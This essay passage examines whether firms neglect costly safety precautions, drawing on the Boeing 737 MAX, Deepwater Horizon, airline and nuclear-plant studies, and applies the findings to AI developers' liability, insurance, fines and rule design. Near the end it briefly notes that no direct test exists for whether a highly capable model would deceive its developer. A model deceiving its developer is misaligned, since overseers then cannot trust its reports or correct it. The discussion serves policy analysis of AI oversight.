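Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course and no simulator time. It advertised this to airlines, and in December 2011 it guaranteed Southwest Airlines that it would pay $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly both types interchangeably. It would also cover the cost of any training beyond ten hours.

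A few hours in a simulator cost little compared with an airliner, but Boeing's promises had made them expensive for the company. The committee puts the possible payment to Southwest at nearly $400 million, or about 13% of the $3 billion development cost. That total seems to include 115 aircraft on which Southwest had only an option. Without them, the payment would be $280 million, or about 9%. Boeing might have owed other customers money too, since the MAX programme's former general manager told the committee that Boeing would have had to compensate airlines "in some manner". At $1 million per aircraft, compensation for the more than 3,600 on order in March 2017 would have exceeded $3.6 billion.

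Time was also a motive, because there were few MAX simulators. In January 2020 American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If pilots train in pairs for four hours and the simulator runs 20 hours a day, it can handle ten pilots a day, so training them all would take about 14 months. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned managers that, for this reason, a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers.

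Boeing gained by avoiding these payments, and airlines gained from cheaper training and earlier use of their new aircraft. The goal also discouraged design changes. Boeing left out a backup system for estimating airspeed, partly because adding it might have led to simulator training. In a 2013 internal email, a Boeing employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

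Boeing also neglected a much cheaper precaution. It had intended every MAX to alert pilots when its two sensors of this type disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional extra. Boeing knew this, but it scheduled the fix for 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines. After the first crash, it got a fix approved in about four months. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, do not consider the alert critical to safety. The committee argues that the alert could have exposed the faulty sensor a day before the first crash, when another crew struggled with the same aircraft.

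The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. It also found that the goal of avoiding simulator training had undermined safety throughout the programme, but it did not conclude that the training would have prevented the crashes. Training would have helped only if it had covered an MCAS failure, and Boeing assumed that pilots didn't need to know MCAS existed. Two senior programme managers said they had been largely unaware of the Southwest contract, so the rebate may have had little influence on the engineers, though the wider goal clearly influenced them.

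In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, at least 45 times $400 million, the largest figure for the Southwest payment. Spending that $400 million on a precaution would have paid off if it lowered the chance of such a loss by just over two percentage points. Boeing also seems to have borne most of the harm. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the deaths were a loss of about $3.5 billion, and much of Boeing's $18 billion was compensation for its customers' losses.

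A low internalised share therefore explains this case poorly. More likely, Boeing badly underestimated the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but the company kept assuming that pilots would react quickly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

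### The cement test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010* (Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis, 2012) reports that 11 of the 126 workers on board died and 17 were injured.

BP was preparing to close the well temporarily. Its contractor Halliburton had just pumped in cement to keep oil and gas out. A cement bond log, a test that uses sound to check how well cement has stuck to the pipe, might have revealed a flaw. The test takes 9 to 12 hours, according to a congressional letter reproduced by the law firm Siskinds. In a mid-April review, BP had judged the cement job unlikely to succeed. A crew from another contractor, Schlumberger, was on the rig that morning to run the test, but BP told the crew it did not need them.

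Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) reports that the rig cost BP more than $500,000 a day to lease and more than $1 million a day to operate. The test would have used $375,000 to $500,000 of rig time if the second figure includes the first, or $560,000 to $750,000 if the two are separate costs. Schlumberger's fee would have been extra, so $1 million is a reasonable round figure for the whole test. That is at most 1% of the cost of a well that takes 100 days to drill at more than $1 million a day.

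BP was the main company to gain from skipping the test and from other shortcuts on the well, and it mostly saved time. A BP official objected to fitting more centralizers, which hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, because they would take ten hours to install. ProgramBusiness' *The Final Oil Spill Report Puts Majority of Blame for Gulf Disaster* (2011) recounts that BP also decided not to set a lockdown sleeve, which helps hold the well's pipe in place, to save five and a half days and $2 million. At $1 million a day, the rig time was worth $5.5 million.

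According to Facing South, the investigating panel concluded that the missing test might have identified the failure but that most operators would not have run it at that stage. Investigators did not say that skipping it caused the blowout. BP conceded that the test might have helped the team find other ways to reduce the risk. The Maritime Executive reports that Halliburton criticised BP for not running the test, but Halliburton had mixed the cement and had an interest in blaming someone else. A HuffPost opinion piece points out that bad cement jobs are common and often repairable, and that bond logs are often inconclusive, especially in the first hours after cementing.

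The crew did run a different test, which checks whether fluid leaks into the well when the pressure inside is reduced. The results showed a problem, but the crew misread them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had written procedures for running or interpreting this test, or had formally trained its staff to do so. Writing a procedure would have cost far less than a bond log and would not have delayed the work, so some of the neglect on the rig had little to do with saving money or time.

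The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *But, who cares, it's done, end of story* attributes the loss of the rig to a series of missteps and "an overall failure of management". It puts BP's bill in the tens of billions of dollars. If the bill was only $20 billion, a $1 million test would have been worthwhile for BP even if it lowered the chance of a blowout by 1 in 20,000. BP paid without going bankrupt, so the limit bankruptcy puts on a company's losses doesn't explain its choice either.

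| | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Simulator training | Cement bond log |
| Cost avoided | $280 million to $395 million to Southwest, plus other compensation and delay | About $1 million, mostly rig time |
| Share of the project | 9–13% of the development cost | At most 1% of a 100-day well |
| Who gained | Boeing and its customers | BP |
| Motive | Money and time | Mostly time |
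| Later cost to the firm | More than $18 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |

These comparisons rely on hindsight. If most operators skipped the bond log at that stage, many must have done so without a blowout, but investigators study only the wells that blow out. Finding out whether companies usually neglect safety when it costs them money requires looking at both careful and careless firms.

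### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether 35 large American airlines had more accidents after a year of poor profits, between 1957 and 1986. Comparing accidents with profits from the same year could mistake the effect for the cause, because accidents are expensive.

Her model treats accidents as rare, random events whose rate depends on the airline's circumstances:

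expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* − 0.969*m* + other factors).

Here *m* is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, and *a* is a constant. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights and conditions that changed for every airline from year to year. In the model, an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, would have 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

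The effect is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to almost 1% more. The estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked only because good managers produce both.

The link between profits and accidents was strongest among small airlines and unclear among the largest. The difference was sharper in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines may find it easier to borrow when money is short.

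Small airlines may also have less to lose. A company close to bankruptcy won't pay the full cost of a crash, so the share of that cost it internalises falls as its finances get worse. Rose's results are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with airlines wanting to replace old aircraft and being unable to raise the money, and she could not separate the two explanations with her data.

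BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study, by a researcher named Madsen, of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that is right, the most dangerous time is when managers are close to a target and a small saving might let them reach it. An airline in serious trouble would be safer than Rose's results suggest.

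Rose used the level of profit and Madsen used its distance from a goal, so both could be partly right. Stamolampros cites two further studies, from 2004 and 2005, on how pressure on individual airlines affects their accident records, and suggests that when a major cost such as fuel rises, an airline may spend less on labour or maintenance.

Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and he argues that market failures leave little difference in safety among mainstream carriers. Passengers have no practical way to compare maintenance as they do fares, which makes it hard for them to punish a careless airline.

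### Nuclear plants after a change of owner

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make a quick profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved.

She compared the change at reactors that switched owners with the change over the same period at reactors that did not. Suppose unplanned shutdowns fell from 1 a year to 0.6 at the first group and from 1 to 0.7 at the second. She would attribute only the extra fall of 0.1 to the new owners, because the other 0.3 also occurred at reactors that kept their owners. This works if shutdowns would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. Hausman found no significant difference in their earlier safety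 records, and the sales depended largely on which states deregulated electricity.

An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these changes after a transfer:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Unplanned changes in power | 17% fewer |
| Fires | 46% fewer |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | 35% fewer |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | 25% lower |
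| Average radiation exposure per worker | 18% lower |

The first three estimates are imprecise, though the data rule out even moderate increases. The improvement was larger and clearer per unit of electricity generated. This measure accounts for the new owners running their reactors more, which gave each one more chances to have an accident.

Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, explains that managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents. A reactor costs little extra to run once it is built, so almost all the revenue lost in a shutdown is lost profit. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle. A regulated utility could pass some of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners couldn't. This is good evidence that the profit motive can encourage safety,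 and it fits the earlier argument that a firm takes more care when it bears more of the cost of failure.

Some owners also bought expensive protection. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls that around 1990 the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator, although its two reactors already had two each. The company may have wanted protection against a meltdown, or a spare so it could keep producing electricity during repairs. Ignoring inflation, the generator would pay for itself if it prevented about a hundred days of lost output from one reactor.

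Hausman's evidence is weakest for the worst accidents. She couldn't observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she relied on smaller events, many of which cost the owner money by stopping production. Preventing those events regularly saves money, but a precaution against a meltdown would probably never do so during a manager's career. Hausman (2014) also notes that some ageing American plants may struggle to stay profitable. If Rose's finding applies to reactors too, owners that took good care of profitable plants may become less careful with unprofitable ones.

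Companies' own safety records can mislead. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow reporting rules more closely but did not change how carefully they managed safety. A plant under closer watch could therefore appear more dangerous simply because its managers report more. Hausman reduced this problem by choosing events that are hard to hide, such as unplanned drops in a reactor's output, which show up on the meter that measures electricity sent to the grid.

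### What carries over to AI

Time pressure is the most direct parallel between these cases and AI development. BP paid for its rig by the day, Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, and an AI developer may lose ground to a rival while its finished model waits for tests. Managers in all three positions can estimate the losses from a day's delay much more easily than the risk of going ahead.

The prospect of a huge loss also does not reliably prevent neglect. Boeing and BP both had billions at stake, and both had received warnings from their own staff or tests. AI developers have even less evidence for estimating the chance of a disaster. The airlines in Rose's study had about 980 accidents, barely enough to detect an effect of profits. AI laboratories have had far too few serious incidents for a similar study.

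Hausman's finding should apply to failures that interrupt a developer's own work. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, it lost time and output, much as the owner of an idle reactor does, so it has a commercial reason to prevent another incident. The finding is much less reassuring about a catastrophe that would do more damage than the developer could pay for.

The legal setting also differs, because every airline and reactor in these studies had to meet detailed safety standards and admit government inspectors. Hausman therefore shows that profit-seeking owners took good care of their plants when the law already required a high minimum. AI developers face mostly documentation and reporting duties, so her result is weak evidence of how they would behave if left to the market.

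The aviation industry can also correct a mistake in a way that AI developers may not be able to. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and Boeing later changed the software and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

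## What would make developers pay for safety, and how strong must it be?

Liability, insurance and customers give AI developers good reasons to prevent ordinary failures, but much weaker reasons to prevent a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what a developer could pay or an insurer would cover. If inspectors can check whether developers follow a safety rule, the penalty for breaking it has to exceed only what the developer saves by doing so, which is little when safety is cheap. In the earlier worked example, a fine of about $280 million could be enough to prevent neglect of a risk of $100 billion in harm.

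### Liability and bankruptcy

Dean Ball, in the passage Baker quotes, imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion. The first $800 billion in damages would wipe out its owners' stake, so they would lose nothing more from the remaining $4.2 trillion.

Baker thinks Ball goes too far in saying that the company has "little incentive" to prevent an attack. In Baker's model, a company that can buy safety gradually spends $13.3 million on preventing an attack that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, but the best amount for society is $35.2 million. The company's choice still leaves more than $100 million of expected harm.

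As a developer grows, it bears a larger share of any given loss. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its owners could now lose the equivalent of 30% of Ball's $5 trillion, up from 16%. But a larger developer also has more users and probably more capable models, so the largest loss it could cause may grow as fast as the company does.

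Victims could collect far less than the owners would lose, because much of the $1.5 trillion reflects hopes of future profit that a disaster would destroy. thezvi puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before the sale, which raised over $100 billion more. The company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever remained.

Anthropic might still be able to pay for an accident that did $100 billion of harm, in which case its liability would be limited mainly by what victims could prove. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* notes that most American liability for accidents arises from negligence, so victims usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The article proposes treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with explosives, where a company must pay for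 the harm it causes even if it was careful.

That would help when courts can't determine how much testing was reasonable, but not when the developer can't pay for the harm. A clear negligence standard would work better then, since it can lead a firm to take the ideal level of care even if it pays for only part of the harm.

Courts have so far had few chances to apply either rule to software. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that software has mostly escaped the liability other industries face and predicts that AI will change this. Until that happens, the legal part of a developer's internalised share is probably well below what its wealth would allow.

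### Insurance

An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to insist on precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, lists ways it could do so, such as charging careless clients more, carrying out inspections and refusing to cover firms that ignore a safety code. Insurers can also fund safety research. But insurance weakens a client's own reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The paper explains that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

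The outcome depends on how well the insurer can judge the risk. If it covered all the harm in the worked example and knew the firm's true risk, it would charge at least $1 billion if the firm did no safety work and $50 million if it did the ideal amount. The firm would then spend $150 million on safety to get the lower premium. But if the insurer couldn't tell careful clients from careless ones and charged everyone the same, the firm would have no financial reason to spend even the $35 million it spends without insurance.

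Developers are unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily. Insuring against the $5 trillion attack would cost at least $500 million at Baker's odds, but his company expects to lose only $40 million on average. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters, and so have a reason to support strict inspections. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer of its own, since that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny.

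Critics of this approach have found that insurers in other markets charge too little in order to win business and let clients satisfy them by ticking boxes. A single insurer would avoid this problem too. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the article.

The existing insurance market is far from this. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also says its existing policies may be insufficient and that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so such warnings are weak evidence by themselves.

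However, other evidence supports them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the harm in the worked example. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. That would avoid moral hazard but leave nobody outside the company to demand precautions.

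Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new policies written for AI cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. Others exclude systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

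Investors might take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge based on its safety practices.

Suppose the firm in the worked example issued $10 billion of these bonds and could avoid a surcharge of one percentage point by doing the ideal amount of safety work. It would spend $115 million more on safety, but it would save $100 million a year in interest and bear $45 million less of the expected harm. The bonds would give it enough reason to do the work, although they would cover only a tenth of the damage. Setting the surcharge would require a standard way to assess safety, so bond investors would face the same difficulty as insurers.

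### Customers

A company that builds its product on someone else's AI model has its own reputation to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* studies one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle bookings. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty. In the main version of the paper's analysis, the provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

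The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies add their own safety training before they compete for travellers. The provider's data suits the agencies' needs less well than their own data does, so *n* of its training examples are equivalent to only *n*^*ρ* of theirs, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1.

If *ρ* is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of an agency's own. An agency that wants the equivalent of 300 will add 200. If the provider quadruples its data, that data becomes worth 200 and the agency adds only 100, so the chatbot is no safer than before. The provider makes the final product safer only when it uses more than 90,000 examples, because 90,000 are already worth the 300 the agency wants.

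The provider may invest too little in safety even to maximise the industry's own profit, because the agencies keep part of the gain when they negotiate the fee. It buys a quarter of the profit-maximising amount of data if the agencies pay a flat subscription and do some training themselves, both sides have equal bargaining power, and *ρ* is one half. It invests even less if the fee rises with use. It invests more when there are more agencies, because they can all use the same safer model.

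A legal minimum for the finished product's safety has no effect if the market already exceeds it. A higher minimum makes the product safer, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or cause agencies to give up the model. Larger fines for accidents also increase safety investment and reduce profits. Subsidies should go to the agencies if they are still adding training, and otherwise to the provider.

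These results assume perfect enforcement and identical agencies, none of which gains enough from the model to drive out the others. The main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and the analysis does not cover catastrophes. It is best read as an account of failures that customers notice.

Customers can give developers a strong incentive to prevent those failures. If an incident cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, the company would lose about $1.7 billion a quarter, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The incentive is weaker for precautions against biological weapons, because most of the people those precautions protect are not customers.

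Developers can lose business by being cautious as well as by being careless, because some buyers want fewer restrictions. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

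### Research that rivals can copy

In the worked example, the single firm would pay only about $15 million for safety research worth up to $800 million to society. Spillovers make such research even harder to fund than in that example.

Suppose four identical developers could all use the results of the research. Together they would be willing to pay about $60 million for it, and it would be worth up to $3.2 billion to society. If it cost $40 million, they could profitably fund it at $10 million each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If it cost $100 million, they would be $40 million short even if they cooperated perfectly, and the research would need outside funding.

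A developer that kept its safety method secret would keep any commercial advantage from it, but its rivals' models would remain dangerous. The developer also has a selfish reason to share the method, since a rival's accident could hurt its own business, but that interest doesn't lead it to consider the benefit to the public.

### How large a fine?

Suppose regulators in the worked example require the ideal $150 million of safety work and can check whether the firm has done it. If the firm obeys, it spends $150 million and bears $5 million of expected harm, for a total of $155 million. The level of safety work it would choose on its own would bring its total cost to $85 million, so it saves $70 million by breaking the rule.

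A fine deters the firm if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds this saving. At a 25% chance, the fine has to be just over $280 million, or about 0.3% of the harm an accident would do. The firm can afford such a fine, so the limit that bankruptcy puts on liability doesn't matter, and inspectors can act before an accident happens.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Saving from breaking the rule | Fine needed, 25% detection | Fine needed, 5% detection |
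|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $39 million | $193 million |
| 10% | $70 million | $280 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1% | $140 million | $561 million | $2.8 billion |

The fine needed to make a firm pay for safety is only twice as large for a firm that bears 1% of the harm as for one that bears 10%, because no firm can save more by neglecting safety than the safety would have cost.

The price of safety matters much more here than it did to the firm's voluntary choice. As long as the firm would buy some safety without the rule, it saves

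(*c*/*k*)·(ln(1/*f*) − 1 + *f*)

by breaking it, where *c* is the price of a unit of safety work, *k* is the fraction of the remaining risk that each unit removes and *f* is the firm's share of the harm. Halving the price halves the saving, so a fine of $140 million would be enough, even though the ideal standard becomes stricter. People who expect cheap safety to solve the problem have a much better argument if there is also a rule to enforce.

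Governments could offer a reward instead of threatening a fine. *Liability for Misuse of Models* examines Ball's proposal to protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they volunteer for certification by approved private bodies. But this protection is worth no more than the liability it removes. If the firm's 10% share came entirely from such lawsuits, its total costs without the certificate would be $85 million, so it wouldn't spend $150 million to get one. The offer would work only if developers already faced serious liability, and certified developers would then have less reason to do more than the certificate required.

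### When a fine fails

The fine must be much larger if safety work delays a model while rivals keep going. In the earlier race example, a six-week delay cost $3 billion. Breaking the rule would then save the firm about $3.07 billion, and at a 25% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $12 billion. Even if the rule delayed every rival equally, $400 million of lost sales would raise the necessary fine to about $1.9 billion.

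If safety tests delay a release, a regulator could address this more directly by keeping the model off the market until it passes, so that the developer can't gain time by skipping them. This works for models on sale, but not for those a laboratory uses only in its own research, unless inspectors can see them.

Fines also fail if inspectors can't tell whether a firm has complied. Suppose they penalise a careless firm with probability *d* and wrongly penalise a careful one with probability *w*. Being careful then reduces the chance of a fine only by *d* − *w*, so the fine must exceed

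saving / (*d* − *w*).

With *d* at 25% and *w* at 10%, the fine in the worked example rises from $280 million to $467 million. If *w* is 20%, it is $1.4 billion. When careful and careless firms are equally likely to be penalised, no fine is large enough.

Inspectors can count tests or check that a laboratory has isolated a model, but they can't yet measure how much the tests or the isolation reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A rule based on the number of tests might lead a developer to run thousands of easy ones.

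Inspectors may also be less strict if developers pay them. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that the proposed independent certifiers of AI systems would need access to developers' systems and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. He fears that, because developers would pay them, they would repeat the conflicts of interest at credit-rating agencies. *Liability for Misuse of Models* recounts that Ball cites a London stock market where companies must hire an approved private adviser and the advisers compete for clients. Competition might lower the price of certification, but an adviser that needs clients also has a reason not to be too strict.

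Stout, who distrusts broad regulation, prefers narrow rules about dangerous capabilities and who can use them. One possibility is identity checks like those banks run on their customers. Inspectors could test compliance by trying to open accounts with false papers, so a modest fine might be enough to enforce the rule. However, identity checks would not address a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory.

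### Existing fines

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A fine in 2026 could therefore reach $138 million, about half the amount needed in the worked example.

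Revenue has grown so fast that the limit will soon be much higher. If Anthropic's fourth quarter of 2026 only matches its third, it will earn about $50 billion in the year and could face a fine of $1.5 billion in 2027:

| Situation, with 25% detection | Fine needed | EU maximum for Anthropic, 2026 | EU maximum for Anthropic, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no delay | $280 million | $138 million | $1.5 billion |
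| Six-week delay for every developer | $1.9 billion | $138 million | $1.5 billion |
| Six-week delay while rivals keep going | $12.3 billion | $138 million | $1.5 billion |

The 2027 maximum fine would be enough to deter the violation in the worked example even if the Commission caught only one violation in twenty, but it would not deter a developer with a $3 billion lead to protect, even one that was certain to be caught. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale or withdraw it, which may deter a leading developer more than the fine.

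These are maximum penalties, and the Commission would first have to show that a developer had broken a duty. The Act sets no numerical limit on the systemic risk that may remain, so a developer that spent $35 million instead of $150 million could argue that it had done enough.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is much weaker. At a 25% chance of detection, it deters a violation only if the developer would save less than $250,000. That may be enough to make companies publish a document they have already written, but not to make them pay for $150 million of safety work.

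### What should a rule require?

A government could require developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety or to achieve a certain safety result. It could also subsidise the work, or just require developers to publish what they spend on it.

| Policy | What someone has to check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | The purpose of each project | Relabel ordinary research |
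| Maximum chance of an accident | A probability that nobody can measure | Make optimistic assumptions |
| Required safeguards or test results | Settings, access and scores | Prepare only for the test |
| Subsidy | The purpose of each project | Claim money for ordinary research |
| Published spending | The definitions and the accounts | Choose a flattering definition |

A firm could meet a minimum share for safety spending without reducing harm, even if the minimum were set at the ideal level. In the worked example, that level is 1.5% of the firm's $10 billion budget. The firm could reach it by relabelling $115 million of other research, little more than 1% of that research. Its reported safety spending would be four times as high, but the expected harm would stay at $500 million.

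The AI Futures Project's proposal, described earlier, would make companies publish the results of research they count as safety, so that other research relabelled as safety would help their rivals.

A required share can still be useful if most of the new money pays for real safety work. Baker considers a case where spending forced by regulation is half as effective as voluntary spending. If that were true of the extra $115 million, expected harm would fall from $500 million to $158 million, rather than to $50 million. Safety spending and expected harm would then total $308 million, compared with $535 million without the rule.

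The ideal share also falls when safety work gets cheaper or the firm's budget grows faster than the danger, so a fixed 1.5% requirement could soon be too high.

Requiring a result lets the developer find the cheapest way to achieve it. The obvious result to require is a low chance of catastrophe, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from a firm's clean record about whether it had achieved that. If the chances in the worked example are annual, the firm that spends $35 million has a 95% chance of going ten years without an accident, and one that spends the ideal amount has a 99.5% chance.

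Regulators have to use substitutes, such as testing whether a safeguard stops attacks the developer hasn't seen. Developers would find it much harder to pass such a test by relabelling other work as safety work, and keeping the attacks secret makes it harder to prepare only for the test. A classifier that uses 1% of inference compute is well suited to this kind of test because inspectors can attack it themselves. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a highly capable model would deceive its developer.

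Subsidies avoid the need for fines but can be expensive. To make the firm in the worked example choose the ideal amount, the government would have to pay 90% of the price of each unit, or $135 million in total. This is worth paying if it removes $450 million of expected harm. But the firm would also receive 90 cents for every dollar of ordinary research it passed off as safety work. Grants for particular studies, with results that everyone can use, are easier to check and help with the spillover problem.

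Publishing spending figures would cost developers very little and might reveal sudden cuts. It would change a low spender's behaviour only if the reaction from staff, customers or investors cost that company more than $70 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, losing only a few large contracts could be enough. But if customers reward high figures, developers gain by defining safety broadly, so regulators would need to set a common definition before they could compare companies' figures.
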